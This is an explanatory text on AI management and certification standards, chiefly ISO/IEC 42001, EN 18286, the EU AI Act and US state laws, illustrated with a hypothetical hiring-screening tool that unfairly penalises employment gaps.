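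An internal audit checks whether people follow the procedure. An organisation may do its own internal audits or hire somebody to do them. In a management review, the directors decide whether the procedure is good enough and whether it needs more money.

### The clauses of ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is open to any organisation that provides or uses AI, so the screening provider and the employer could both adopt it. It has the same clause structure as ISO's standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001), so a company that already follows one of those can extend its management system to AI.

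| Clause | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| 4 Context | Determines its role with respect to its AI systems, whose needs it has to consider, and which activities the management system covers |
| 5 Leadership | Adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities |
| 6 Planning | Sets risk criteria and objectives, plans how to assess and treat risks, and defines a process for assessing effects on people and society |
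| 7 Support | Provides resources, competent staff and documents |
| 8 Operation | Carries out the assessments and treatment |
| 9 Performance evaluation | Monitors results, audits itself and holds management reviews |
| 10 Improvement | Corrects failures and removes their causes |

Clause 6 contains most of the risk cycle. The organisation sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and designs an assessment that would give consistent and comparable results if repeated. It considers the consequences for itself, individuals and societies, and compares the results with its criteria. Designated managers must then approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risks.

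At the screening provider, a named manager would therefore sign for the 240 wrongful rejections a year that remain after retraining and the second look. The signature makes it hard for that manager to claim later not to have known about them. But the ISO/IEC standard sets no upper limit on what a manager may accept, so signing for the original 960 could also conform to it if the company's own criteria allowed that many.

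The standard uses the organisational meaning of risk, so the organisation looks for risks that help or hinder its AI objectives. The impact assessment partly makes up for this by having the organisation work out what its systems could do to individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. A note allows an organisation to adopt the product safety definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51. The screening provider would do well to adopt that definition, but an auditor could not require it.

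### Controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A of the standard is a reference list of 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *ISO 42001 Controls*, a guide from the compliance company Konfirmity. They cover policy, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI life cycle, data, transparency, use and relationships with third parties. A *control* here is any measure that maintains or modifies risk, such as a written policy or a change to the software.

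The organisation first decides which controls it needs to address its risks. It then compares them with Annex A to check that it has not missed any, and adds its own where those in the annex are not enough. It records the result in a *statement of applicability*, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls.

The screening provider might include controls on data because past hiring decisions may have disfavoured people with gaps. It might leave out a control on suppliers because it built the model itself and buys no data. It would add the second look as a control of its own. If it built the next version on another company's general-purpose model, it would have to revise the statement, because the reason for leaving out suppliers would no longer hold.

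One permitted reason for excluding a control is that the risk assessment does not show a need for it. A provider that never noticed the penalty for employment gaps could therefore exclude a control on data quality and give a reason that looks sound. Even so, a written reason is easier to challenge than no reason, since an auditor who knows something about hiring could ask how the company concluded that its data posed no risk.

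### How certification works

An organisation can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without telling anyone. If it wants a certificate, it hires a certification body. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for these bodies on top of the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1. Certification runs roughly as follows:

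1. The certification body and its client agree on the scope, and the body works out how long the audit will take and what the auditors need to know.
2. Auditors carry out the initial audit in two stages. Normally they look at documents and readiness first, and then at whether staff do what the documents describe.
3. The certification body reviews the audit report and decides whether to issue the certificate.
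4. Auditors return for surveillance audits. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, an online summary, gives a three-year cycle with surveillance every year. The body can suspend or withdraw the certificate, or narrow its scope.

Certification bodies are not allowed to advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also cannot carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". They can give public courses with generic content, and can mention possible improvements during an audit if they do not recommend a specific solution. These rules stop auditors from assessing their own work, but certification bodies still face commercial pressure because clients can switch to a competitor.

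Each auditor needs at least four years of practical work in IT or data protection and at least one year of work with AI systems. They must also have completed 24 hours of training, and either ten days of auditing or three full audits within the past five years. Until the end of 2027, an audit team leader may count information security audits in place of AI audits, presumably because few people had led an AI audit when the standard came out.

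Every member of the team must also know the typical risks of the client's line of business. This could help with the screening tool, since somebody who knows recruitment is more likely to notice that the list of hazards omits career breaks. A year of experience with AI is probably enough to audit a simple scoring model, but it is very little for judging whether a developer of the most capable models has tested them properly.

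Clients can tell the certification body that some information, such as source code, raw data or records of how well controls work, is too confidential to show. The body then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without that information. If not, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. If the screening provider withheld its test applications and the body accepted this, the auditors would see a report of 60 errors in 1,000 cases but could not check whether the labels were right.

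### What a certificate shows

A certificate is evidence that the organisation ran a management system that met the standard, within the stated scope, when the auditors looked. It is not evidence that a particular model is safe. Suppose two companies sell screening tools:

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for wrongly marking down applicants with gaps | 8% | 20% |
| Tested error rate | 6% | 15% |
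| Manager accepts the residual risk | Yes | Yes |
| Staff follow the procedure | Yes | Yes |
| Certificate | Yes | Yes |

The two certificates would look the same, although Provider B's tool makes two and a half times as many errors. To prevent misunderstanding, ISO/IEC require the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A brochure that calls the tool "certified AI" would therefore be misleading.

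The certificate must also name the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. An employer about to buy a tool could ask for that statement and check whether the scope includes the product, because a large company can certify one division and leave out another.

A certificate still has some value for the employer, because if the tool goes wrong, a certified provider should have somebody responsible for dealing with the problem and a process for removing its cause. Buyers who want assurance about the tool itself need a product certification scheme, which can use the certificate as one input.

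### EN 18286 and the AI Act

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 does not meet this requirement, so CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announces it as the first published standard to support the Act. The standard will take full legal effect only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

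CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft released for comment in October 2025, defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, while ISO 9001 also counts customers' expectations. The difference matters for the screening tool because its customers are employers, who could be pleased with a tool that fills vacancies quickly even if it treats carers unfairly.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 (October 2025 draft) |
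|---|---|---|
| Users | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Providers, mainly of high-risk systems |
| Aim | Responsible use of AI in pursuit of the organisation's objectives | Compliance with the AI Act |
| Risk | Effect of uncertainty, good or bad | Probability and severity of harm |
| Measures | The organisation chooses controls and gives reasons | The provider chooses measures that meet each essential requirement of the Act |
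| Internal audit | Has its own clause | Has no clause of its own |
| Serious incidents | No clause of their own | Reporting has its own clause |

The JRC wrote in 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act", although some of its clauses could be useful. As described earlier, the standard addresses risks to an organisation, while the Act addresses risks to people. Their approaches also differ, because the standard covers how an organisation works, whereas the Act requires each high-risk system to comply when it goes on sale. Provider B in the example could therefore hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still be unable to sell its tool lawfully.

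In March 2026 CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. According to the endorsement notice, CEN adopted the text, which ISO/IEC published in December 2023, "without any modification", so the gaps are the same as before. A buyer might miss this and take the "EN" in the name to mean that the standard now satisfies European law.

EN 18286 is more specific about the people a system affects, and an annex describes how to consult them about fundamental rights. To check that a risk control protects those rights, a provider can talk to affected people or their representatives, test the control in real conditions, or bring in independent experts. For example, the screening provider could ask a carers' organisation to review the second look. When judging severity, the provider would consider how many people the harm reaches, whether anyone can put it right, and whether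 it falls on children or others at disproportionate risk.

A provider that follows EN 18286 still has to work out how to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, logging, human oversight and accuracy. CEN lets the provider choose among harmonised standards, specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards and its own technical solutions. For risk management, the provider would normally use prEN 18228. Companies that already have an ISO/IEC 42001 system do not have to start again, because an annex shows which clauses of the two management system standards correspond.

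### Four risk responsibilities

For the most capable models, the EU's Code of Practice specifies who does what more precisely than either standard. Its Commitment 8 divides the work into four responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines them in detail. The last column lists typical holders of such roles in large companies.

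| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board |
| Risk ownership | Managing the risks from a model from day to day | The heads of research and product |
| Risk support and monitoring | Advising the owners and checking their work as it goes on | A chief risk officer |
| Risk assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements work | The head of internal audit |

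Dividing the four responsibilities addresses a conflict of interest, since whoever owns the risk from a model usually also wants to launch it. A risk officer with no product to sell has less at stake when reviewing the same test results, but may still depend on the chief executive for a budget. The auditor can bypass both and report directly to the board. If one person held all four responsibilities, the company would in effect have no check. A start-up with 20 employees may have trouble finding four suitable people, although few companies of that size train models covered by the Code's safety chapter.

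Providers must describe this allocation in their Safety and Security Frameworks and give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because AISI's tests showed that an evaluation with too little of it can underestimate a model's abilities.

Finally, providers have to promote a healthy risk culture. This is probably the hardest part to audit, because staff who are afraid to report a problem may also be afraid to tell the auditor. The European Commission report concentrates on the allocation of responsibilities, which it identifies as the area most in need of clarification, and provides a checklist for it.

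### Annual audits in Illinois

Most rules for frontier developers leave companies to check their own work. A law that the Illinois governor signed on 7 July 2026 requires large developers to hire an independent third party to do this every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the requirement applies to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. It takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

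According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Illinois law and assesses its internal controls for compliance. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in AI safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also calls for conflict-of-interest screening and has rules on publishing the reports. Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit.

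Like the Californian law, the Illinois law requires large developers to publish and implement a framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), an entry in a database of US bills, lists its subjects, including catastrophic risk assessment, safeguards, internal governance and risks from internal use. How useful the audit is will depend heavily on how specific the framework is. An auditor could check the screening provider's 8% commitment against its test results, but could check little in a promise to keep errors "at an appropriate level". An audit would help most where outsiders cannot see whether a company kept its promises, as in the dispute over OpenAI's unpublished risk tiers.

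The first AI auditors will have to work out much of their method themselves. Financial auditors have detailed rules on what counts as sufficient evidence. ISO/IEC 42006 provides something comparable for audits of AI management systems, but it doesn't cover how to judge whether a test for cyberattack capabilities was good enough.

Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process for staff who are afraid to speak up, with monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. This gives the board information that doesn't pass through the managers responsible for the risk. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million the first time a developer breaks it and $3 million after that.

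### Selection and effect

Whether any of this reduces harm is an empirical question, and a simple comparison between certified and uncertified companies cannot answer it. Careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate in the first place. This is a *selection effect*. Suppose a researcher collected average error rates for applicants with gaps across many invented screening tools:

| Providers | Before certification | After certification | Change |
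|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 9% | 7% | −2 points |
| Never certified, over the same period | 12% | 11% | −1 point |

Afterwards, the certified providers' error rate is 4 points lower than the other group's, but it was already 3 points lower before anyone had a certificate. The certified group therefore improved by 1 point more, which is the best estimate of the effect of certification. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that both groups would have changed equally without certification, so researchers often *match* each certified company with similar uncertified ones first.

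Two large studies have applied this kind of reasoning to OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. The standard is a useful precedent for ISO/IEC 42001 because both require certain processes without specifying the results they must achieve. OHSAS 18001 later became the basis for ISO 45001, one of the most widely used management system standards.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Using matching and a difference-in-differences analysis, they also estimated that certification reduced the number of injury and illness cases by 20%, and the number of cases that led to a job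 transfer or restricted work by 24%.

The sample was smaller than the number of certifications on record. A podcast episode on the study, *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health safety management system*, mentions ten certification bodies and just over 1,300 certifications. BSI, a company that sells certification, says the research focused on roughly 300 certified workplaces. Many of the others were probably missing from the injury survey. BSI also calls the result conclusive proof of the standard's benefits, which is too strong a claim for one observational study.

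A Danish study reached a different conclusion. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 workplaces that adopted a certified system with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not, using national registers for 2010 to 2018. They measured the risk of severe accidents as a ratio between the groups:

| Time | Risk at adopters relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
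|---|---|---|
| Two years before certification | 0.86 | 0.76 to 0.98 |
| Three years after certification | 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.97 |

The 15% difference in severe accidents in the second row overstates the effect of certification, because the first row shows that nearly all of this advantage existed two years before the certificate. The researchers also found no decrease in all reportable accidents, which include milder ones.

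The Danish study does not rule out an effect, however. If the two ratios are treated as independent estimates, their confidence intervals are compatible with anything from an 18% fall to an 18% rise in relative risk after certification. An 18% fall would be close to the American estimate. Dyreborg and colleagues also point out that adopters may have improved while they were preparing for the audit. In that case the standard did some good, but too early to show up in a comparison that starts two years before certification. The American study also counted a broader set of injuries and illnesses, which could explain part of the difference.

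Both studies support the selection effect, so it is the safer finding. The size of any real improvement is much less certain and could range from zero to about a fifth.

### What this means for AI

If safer companies are more likely to get certified, a voluntary certificate helps buyers find them, even if the audit doesn't change how they operate. This benefit disappears once a law makes the audit compulsory, because careless companies then have to take part too. The Illinois audits and the AI Act's quality management requirement can therefore reduce harm only if they change what companies do.

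Management systems may also have a weaker effect for AI than for workplace safety. When a worker is injured on the premises, colleagues notice and the employer often bears part of the cost, so the employer has a steady supply of incidents to learn from. The screening provider hears almost nothing from the people it harms, so its reviews may show a clean record while hundreds of applicants lose a fair chance every year. Its management system would have to include an active search for errors, such as the yearly panel, to work as well as one in a factory.

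In one respect, improvements are easier to make with AI than in a factory, where changing a safety rule means hundreds of workers have to change their habits. When the screening provider retrains its model, the improvement reaches every employer that installs the update.

Nobody can yet repeat the Danish study for ISO/IEC 42001. The standard was published in mid-December 2023, so even an organisation certified immediately has held its certificate for less than three years. Such a study would also need a record of harms, and unfair rejections have no official register like those for workplace accidents. A regulator could work without one by running the same test applications through many screening tools before and after their providers are certified, and through uncertified providers' tools at the same times. The number of tools would matter more than the number of applications, because one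 tool's errors all come from the same model.

Grades for developers' published frameworks cannot replace evidence that their management systems work, because a company could raise its grade by improving its documents without changing its models.

### Costs

More is known about what companies expect to pay. In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI in Europe, with between 5 and about 4,000 employees. The organisations included the model developer Mistral, the defence company Helsing, and companies in health care, finance, manufacturing and legal technology.

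| Who gave the estimate | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| AI providers | About €100,000 a year for compliance staff, plus 10% to 20% of the founders' or managers' time |
| A medical technology company | More than €200,000 for certification |
| Legal technology companies | €200,000 to €300,000 a year |

These figures are companies' forecasts for complying with the AI Act's standards as a whole, made before the standards were finished. With 23 interviews, the range is more informative than an average. The researchers' affiliations also matter. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association, whose members would have to pay these costs, and runs CertifAI, a company that sells AI testing. Ebel also works for CertifAI, and Jäck for the General Catalyst Institute. The association has an interest in high estimates of the burden, while CertifAI gains when other companies have to prove compliance.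 It is hard to tell whether the figures are biased, or in which direction.

Most of the companies also estimated that implementing a single standard would take about 12 months, even with outside help. *Making digital regulation work*, which summarises the study on the OECD's AI website, gives 6 to 12 months. Companies in regulated fields such as medical devices were more confident because they already had similar systems, while early-stage start-ups tended to put off compliance.

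Having a management system is different from having a safe product, as one manufacturer's answer illustrates. The company could document its development process clearly, but it did not know which methods would count as valid for testing how well its AI performed. A standard like ISO/IEC 42001 would help it mainly with documentation, which it could already do.

Much of the cost is the same whatever the size of the business. If the screening provider spends €100,000 a year and its tool scores 80,000 qualified applicants, the cost is €1.25 per applicant. A competitor that spent the same amount but scored a tenth as many applicants would pay €12.50 for each. Kilian and colleagues found that smaller companies saw the burden as disproportionate, and this arithmetic supports that view. But an unfair score harms an applicant just as much when it comes from a small company, so helping small companies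 with the cost would be better than weakening the procedure.

Whether a management system is worth the money depends on its effect, which is uncertain. If it reduced wrongful rejections by 20%, the American estimate for injuries, it would prevent 192 of the 960 a year. That comes to about €520 for each one prevented if the system costs €100,000 a year, and about €1,560 if it costs €300,000. The retraining and the second look together prevented 720. That reduction can't be attributed to the system if the provider would have made both changes without it. But if the provider would never otherwise have found the penalty for gaps, the system was cheap at either price.

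## How law gives a standard its force

Standards bodies cannot force anyone to follow their standards, but lawmakers can attach legal consequences to them. The table shows four ways they have done so. The legal protection a screening provider gets from spending €100,000 a year on a management system depends on these consequences.

| Technique | Example | What a company gains by following the document | What it risks otherwise |
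|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of conformity | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Authorities have to accept that it meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they prove otherwise | It has to prove its compliance in some other way |
| Legal defence | Texas's 2025 AI law | It can escape liability for some violations that it discovers itself | It loses one of several defences |
| Duty to explain | California's SB 53 | No legal protection | A fine if it leaves out the explanation or breaks its own commitments |
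| Code of practice | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A recognised way to show compliance until a standard exists | It has to justify its own method to the Commission |

### Presumption of conformity

Article 40 of the AI Act gives a high-risk AI system a *presumption of conformity* if it conforms to a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then have to treat the system as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity.

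Suppose an inspector doubts that the screening provider's risk management satisfies Article 9, and the evidence is evenly balanced. Without a cited standard, the provider would probably lose, because the Act requires it to demonstrate compliance when an authority asks. If there is a cited standard, the provider only has to show that it followed it, and the inspector then has to prove that the tool breaks the law anyway.

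The protection covers only the requirements in the standard, not other laws, so a rejected applicant could still sue for discrimination. It also depends on the provider following the standard in practice, so a provider that skips the tests gets no protection.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so no authority can fine a provider merely for ignoring one. A provider may use its own method, but its technical documentation must then describe in detail how that method meets the Act's requirements. If the method does not meet them, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and in 2026 the European Union extended this rule to firms that have just outgrown that category. For a company with 400 employees and a turnover of €100 million, the maximum therefore fell from €15 million to €3 million.

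### From request to citation

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight. Each standard goes through these stages:

1. The joint committee, JTC 21, writes a draft.
2. In the *enquiry*, national standards bodies vote and comment on the draft.
3. The committee revises the text, and the national bodies hold a formal vote. Under an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they can skip this vote if the enquiry goes well.
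4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission assesses whether the text accurately reflects the Act.
6. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption begins.

Only EN 18286, the standard on quality management systems, has completed all six. The table compares its progress with that of prEN 18228, the draft on risk management.

| Stage | EN 18286 | prEN 18228 |
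|---|---|---|
| Commission's request | May 2023 | May 2023 |
| Enquiry | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Opened 7 May 2026; the German comment period ended on 11 November |
| Formal vote | Closed 11 June 2026 | Still to come, unless skipped |
| Adoption or publication | Adopted 12 July 2026 | Publication planned for 30 March 2027 |
| Citation | 14 October 2026 | Still to come |

Digital Policy Alert records the citation of EN 18286 as Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Companies can easily mistake publication for citation. BSI, the UK's national standards body, said in a press release on 23 July, *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), that the standard provided a presumption of conformity, which was 83 days too early. The mistake probably did little harm because the duties on high-risk systems had not yet started, but in later years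 a provider could lose a dispute over such a gap.

When the Commission cites a standard, the standard comes with an annex that maps the Act's requirements to its clauses. A provider should read this annex first, because the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements listed there. The draft of EN 18286 was written specifically for Article 17, on quality management, according to adamleonsmith's newsletter article on the enquiry, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

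Lawyers could dispute whether a presumption is available for Article 17. In its request for standards, the European Commission describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which concern the AI system, whereas Article 17 concerns the provider's organisation. However, the 2026 amendment to the Act refers to a presumption for both groups of articles. Lawmakers evidently expect standards like EN 18286 to create a presumption for Article 17, so the broader reading is probably better.

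### What a provider can use before prEN 18228 is ready

Article 17 requires a quality management system that includes the risk management system required by Article 9. A screening provider that follows EN 18286 today can therefore have a presumption of conformity for how it organises its work, but not for the hazard list, the 8% rule or the check on residual risk.

Until the Commission cites prEN 18228, a provider has three main sources of help:

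- **The draft itself.** It shows what the final standard will probably require, but CEN-CENELEC warn on the cover that it may change without notice and that nobody may refer to it as a European Standard.
- **International documents.** ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's AI RMF describe useful practices, and a provider can list them in its technical documentation. Neither gives a presumption.
- **The Commission's guidance.** The amended Act requires guidelines on Articles 8 to 15. It also requires guidance on monitoring after release, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

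In every case, the provider itself must explain how its procedure satisfies Article 9. The dated records described in earlier sections would be its best evidence.

The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, also requires compliance with parts of prEN 18229-1, the unfinished draft on logging and human oversight. CEN plans to publish the logging standard in May 2027, about two months after the risk standard. Providers might therefore be unable to follow all of the risk standard when it is first published.

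The schedule is tight even without further delay. After EN 18286 was adopted, the Commission took 94 days to cite it. If it takes as long with prEN 18228, the citation will come in early July 2027, five months before the Act's duties begin for recruitment tools. But most of the companies that Kilian and colleagues interviewed expected to need about 12 months to implement one standard. A provider that needs that long has to start working from the draft in December 2026.

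Some makers of physical products depend on harmonised standards more heavily than the screening provider, which may assess its own tool with or without them. Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product only if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the amended Article 43 of the European Union's AI Act lets the manufacturer keep this option only if it also applies harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the Act's requirements for the AI system. EN 18286 doesn't cover those requirements. Without standards or specifications that do, the manufacturer has to pay an outside assessor, known as a *notified body*, however good its own procedure is.

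### A defence in Texas, and one that Colorado repealed

American states have used a different technique. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits a few uses of AI, including developing or deploying a system with intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. If a court finds a violation that the company cannot fix, the penalty is between $80,000 and $200,000.

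A company has a defence if it discovers the violation in one of these ways:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes that a violation has occurred
- testing, including red teaming
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review, if the company also substantially complies with a recognised risk management framework

For the last of these, the law names the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile but also accepts other nationally or internationally recognised frameworks. A simple scoring model does not generate content, so the screening provider would probably cite the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001.

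The defence applies only if the company discovers the violation itself, so a company that follows NIST's guidance perfectly but learns of its violation from the attorney general's letter does not qualify. A company that finds the violation by testing qualifies whether or not it follows a framework. The reference to NIST therefore matters mainly to a company that found the violation only through an internal review, such as a lawyer rereading old design documents.

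The meaning of "substantially complies" is also unclear when the guidance is voluntary. NIST's profile contains more than two hundred suggested actions, and NIST does not certify anyone. If a company took 150 of them, it could argue that the rest were irrelevant to it, while the state could argue that the company skipped them because they were hard. A dated record of why the company rejected each remaining action would help it more than the number of actions it took.

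Texas names the most recent version, which also lets a federal agency change the conditions of a state defence. NIST is revising the AI RMF. If it also rewrites the profile, a company in Texas will have to meet the new text to keep the defence, without any vote in the Texas legislature. This keeps the rule up to date, but the framework a company adopted two years earlier may no longer protect it.

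Penalising employment gaps would probably not violate the Texas law in any case. The provider did not intend to disadvantage women or carers, and under that law a disparate impact alone does not prove intent.

Colorado's 2024 act addressed the screening tool's problem much more directly. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including hiring, and its definition of discrimination covered unequal effects as well as unequal treatment. To use the act's defence, a company had to prove both that it had discovered and cured the violation through feedback, testing or internal review, and that it complied with the latest version of the AI RMF, with ISO/IEC 42001 or with an equivalent framework.

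If the screening provider had found the penalty for gaps through its own tests, retrained the model and kept an ISO/IEC 42001 system running, it would have had a good chance of using this defence. A competitor that made the same repair without following any framework would not have had that chance. The framework therefore mattered more in Colorado than it does in Texas, where testing alone is enough.

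Colorado first postponed the act from February to June 2026, then in 2026 repealed and replaced the whole act. The repeal removed the defence, so any protection for companies now depends on the wording of the new law. A company that had adopted ISO/IEC 42001 only to qualify for the defence would still have its management system but would lose the legal benefit.

A defence also protects less than a presumption when the evidence is unclear. Under the EU's rule, a provider that has followed the standard wins if nobody can show whether its system meets the Act. An American defendant has to prove that it met the conditions for its defence, so it loses if the evidence is unclear.

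### A duty to explain in California

California's SB 53 gives standards a weaker role. A large developer of frontier models must describe in its published framework how it approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The law does not name any standard or require the developer to follow one. A developer could apparently satisfy this clause by explaining that it considered ISO/IEC 42001 and found it unsuitable for assessing catastrophic risks.

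The clause requires more of a developer that commits to a document, because the developer must then keep that commitment. As with other commitments in a framework, more precise wording carries more legal risk. The state would struggle to prove that a developer had broken a promise to draw on the NIST AI RMF, but if the developer had promised to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering all its frontier models, the state could ask to see it. The voluntary standard then binds that company, which gets no presumption or defence in return.

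The duty still helps readers. If one developer explains how it uses NIST's evaluation guidelines and its competitor mentions no testing standard, a buyer or journalist can ask the competitor why, though this puts pressure only on companies that care about the answer.

SB 53 creates a stronger link for incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws or guidance documents whose rules on reporting critical safety incidents are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer can then declare that it will follow one of these instead, and the state treats it as complying with California's reporting rules as long as it does. If the developer fails to meet the federal requirements, it breaks Californian law. A federal guidance document that is voluntary elsewhere could therefore become enforceable in California.

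### A code until a standard exists

The EU has no harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models. Article 55 of the AI Act sets duties for providers of the most capable models, including evaluation, risk reduction and incident reporting, and Article 56 provides for codes of practice that explain these duties in detail. Providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that does not follow a code must show the Commission that its own method is adequate. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code of Practice, so this requirement applies to it.

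The European Commission calls codes and standards similar because both are practical tools for complying with the Act, but only standards bring a presumption of conformity. The Commission could therefore find that a signatory that followed the Code in full had still broken Article 55, without having to rebut a presumption. That would be awkward for the Commission because it has endorsed the Code.

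The 2026 amendment left codes with this limited status. Previously, the Commission could approve a code by a formal legal act that made it valid throughout the Union. The European Union removed that power, reasoning that codes have limited legal effect and so do not strictly need formal approval. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and providers can rely on codes that pass.

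This interim arrangement may last for years. The European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says the Commission had not yet requested any standards on general-purpose models. EN 18286 took 41 months from request to citation. If the Commission made a request in January 2027 and the work took equally long, the first standard would be cited in June 2030.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is now 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, that is €1.2 billion, more than a thousand times California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation.

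Enforcement has begun with requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement. These questions are an early step, since the Commission can also evaluate a model itself, demand changes and restrict the model's sale. Companies that sign the Code are still subject to these powers, but signing gives them and the Commission the same list of commitments to discuss, which should shorten any dispute.

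### When the standards are late

The EU leaves the detail of its law to standards, which has an obvious weakness. If the standards do not arrive, companies have duties without the promised instructions. CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's deadline of April 2025 and a second deadline of August 2025. The Act's duties for recruitment tools and other listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but by that date the Commission had not cited any standards.

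In November 2025, the Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support tools, as ETUC reported. The duties for listed uses would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that enough support was available, and those for AI in regulated products 12 months after. Without that confirmation, the duties would have begun on fixed final dates.

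Parliament and the Council kept the final dates and dropped the link. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 sets these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Fixed dates are easier to plan for. Under the proposal, the screening provider might have had only six months' notice. The proposal would also have rewarded delay, because companies that help write standards could have postponed their own duties by working slowly. But with fixed dates, the duties will begin even if the standards are delayed again. Another five-month delay to prEN 18228 would push its citation past 2 December 2027.

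The European Union attributes the postponement mainly to late standards and guidance and to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment systems. Starting on time would have raised costs, and without common standards, countries might have interpreted the same article differently. For example, a screening provider selling in ten countries could have faced ten interpretations of Article 9. Banks, which use AI to judge loan applications, were among those that welcomed the delay, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026).

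One argument against delay is that it would harm the people the Act is meant to protect. Retraining and the second look would together prevent 720 wrongful rejections a year among qualified applicants with employment gaps. If the provider made these changes only when the law required them, a 16-month delay would cause 960 more wrongful rejections (720 × 16 / 12). Discrimination and data protection laws would still apply in the meantime, but they mostly depend on applicants knowing that something went wrong.

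Late standards also justify less delay than they appear to. The final version of prEN 18228 will very probably leave providers to choose their own error limit, as the draft does, and to work out the penalty for gaps themselves, and they can do both today. Without the standard, they lack mainly legal certainty and an agreed order of work. That justifies some delay for product makers who cannot assess themselves without standards, but less for a software company that can.

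The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, only six days before the old deadline. Careful companies therefore had to spend money preparing for that deadline, while competitors that had gambled on a postponement saved it. If companies expect another postponement, fewer of them will prepare for the December 2027 deadline.

The new dates also enlarge an exemption for older systems. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the duties begin. According to the European Union, a provider that has made one lawful sale of a given type and model before that date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. Suppose the screening provider sold the original tool, with its 15% error rate, to one employer on 1 December 2027. It could offer the unchanged tool to every other private employer for years. If it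 later retrained the model to reduce the error rate to 6%, and this was a significant change, it would have to comply with the whole Act. The exemption could therefore discourage the provider from making a repair that applicants need. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if they do not change.

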